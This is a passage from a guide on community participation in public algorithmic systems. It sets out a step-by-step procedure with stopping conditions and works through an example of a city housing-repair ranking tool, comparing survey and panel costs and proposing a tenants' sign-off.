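The procedure below follows the points on which the guides agree and adds an early check on the project owner. Each step has a condition for stopping, because a team that has already arranged to meet stakeholders will find it hard to admit that there is nothing to discuss.

1. *Write down what is fixed*, who fixed it, and what the team would do without any participation. Stop if nothing important is left to decide. The team should then tell people about its plan without calling this participation.
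2. *Agree on the purpose* with a small planning group that includes affected people. Stop if the only aim anyone can name is to win acceptance.
3. *List the open decisions* and who will make each one. If the owner won't consider "do not build", it should say so before inviting anyone. Stop if the planning group thinks the remaining decisions aren't worth people's time.
4. *Choose the people* whom those decisions affect or who know something relevant. Stop if the team can't reach those most at risk, and postpone the decisions that need them.
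5. *Choose the form*, with a budget and a date for each decision. Stop if the money or time won't cover it, and return to step 3 to narrow the scope openly.
6. *Hold the sessions, decide and publish the reasons.* Stop the project if participants have found a serious harm that nobody can fix.
7. *Check the system in use*, and return to step 1 when its purpose or design changes. Stop using it if it fails the standards that people agreed on.

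ECNL points out that telling people the limits at step 3 lets them decide whether to take part. If the team must accept less participation at step 5 than the risks call for, The Alan Turing Institute's *Engage Inclusively* advises documenting the reasons. For step 6, Partnership on AI recommends a clear process for withdrawing from a project when participants identify direct harms. ECNL also considers ending a system a possible result of meaningful engagement.

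The weakness of this procedure is that the owner can ignore every stopping point, so the planning group should have the right to publish its own view at each one. Publishing wouldn't force the city to stop, but councillors and journalists would know that it had carried on.

### Ranking housing repairs

The procedure might work like this for the repair tool. The city has money for software but hasn't signed a contract, and no law requires the tool, so "do not build" is a real option. The total repairs budget and the legal deadlines for dangers such as gas leaks are fixed. The planning group of tenants and repair staff agrees on two purposes: to shorten the wait for dangerous faults and to give tenants a say in what counts as dangerous.

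The tool would clearly justify the effort under the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025), which tells city agencies to prioritize systems with a material impact on people. The guidance defines these to include systems that determine the type or amount of city services someone gets.

The city is considering a survey and a panel, and pays $30 an hour for both.

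| | Survey | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 600 | 12 |
| Time from each | 10 minutes | 15 hours (six sessions of 2.5 hours) |
| Total input | 100 hours | 180 hours |
| Payment to each | $5 | $450 |
| Total payments | $3,000 | $5,400 |

These figures leave out facilitators, interpreters, childcare and staff time, and $30 an hour may be too low. The GovAI Coalition's template invitation offers $100 for a 90-minute session, or about $67 an hour, plus $300 for the community organisation that helps. At that hourly rate, paying the panel would cost $12,000.

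An hour of input costs the same with either method, but the methods suit different purposes. If the city draws the 600 tenants at random and most of them reply, the survey can estimate the share of all tenants who hold a view to within about 4 percentage points. The panel is too small for that, since each member is 8% of it. But panel members have time to learn how a ranking model works and weigh its mistakes, which nobody can do in a ten-minute survey.

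| Decision | What the survey can contribute | What the panel can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the tool | How many tenants have waited too long, and for what | A comparison of the tool with other uses of the money, such as hiring another plumber |
| What counts as urgent | Which faults tenants find hardest to live with | A definition that covers difficult cases, such as mould in the home of a child with asthma |
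| Which records to use | How many tenants gave up reporting faults | An explanation of what past requests leave out |
| Which errors to accept | Very little | A judgement between missed dangers and false alarms |
| What tenants see | Which languages and forms of contact they prefer | Detailed changes to messages and the appeals process |
| How to monitor it | Whether waits have improved, if the city repeats the survey | Which failures should trigger a review |

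The survey should come first here, partly because it can help fill the panel. A small random panel can easily miss a minority, such as tenants who use a wheelchair and depend on a working lift. If they make up 2% of tenants, a random survey of 600 would include about 12 of them. The city can use the survey to ask tenants whether they would join a panel, then reserve places for those with particular needs.

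The city could split its survey budget, spending $2,000 to survey 400 tenants at the start and keeping $1,000 to ask another 200 about the panel's draft definition of "urgent". The second survey would have a wider margin of error, about 7 points, but it would show whether the 12 unusually well-informed panel members had written a definition that other tenants wouldn't accept.

The panel's first two sessions should cover how repairs work now and whether the city needs the tool. If the panel recommends against it and the city agrees, the city will have spent $1,800 on panel payments and nothing on software. Otherwise, the next two sessions would cover the definition of urgency, the records and the errors. All four should happen before the city signs a contract. The New York guidance suggests that the public can comment on what a city asks vendors for and how it chooses between them, so the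 city could include the panel's definition of urgency directly in the tender.

The last two sessions would take place once the vendor has a trial version. Panel members could then test it with fictional requests and check that it places a report of a broken lift where they said it should.

### What a tenants' sign-off would add

So far the city could still ignore everything the panel recommends. If the panel had a sign-off, the city couldn't launch the tool, or later change its definition of urgency, unless the panel agreed. This would give the panel power over those two decisions without adding hours of input or new information. For example, if the vendor updated the tool a year later and it began ranking heating failures below broken lifts, the city would have to explain the change and persuade the panel, rather than accept the update and tell tenants afterwards.

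The city has to arrange the transfer of decision-making power to residents before the first session, because the housing department may not have the authority to make it. In the GovAI Coalition's example of a project that gives residents the final decision, senior leaders or the city council approve the transfer, and legal, policy and finance advisers are consulted.

With a sign-off, the choice of the 12 tenants also matters more, since they could now block something that most tenants want. If the second survey shows that 80% of tenants accept the definition and the panel still refuses, it should have to publish its reasons. Refusing also keeps the old queue in place, which will leave some tenants waiting with dangerous faults. Like the benefit tool's panel, this one therefore needs a deadline and a neutral way to settle a deadlock.

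The contract with the vendor has to match the promise to tenants. If the city owes the full price whether or not the panel approves, it will have a strong reason to press for approval. It could instead pay for the trial version and owe the rest only after the tenants have approved.
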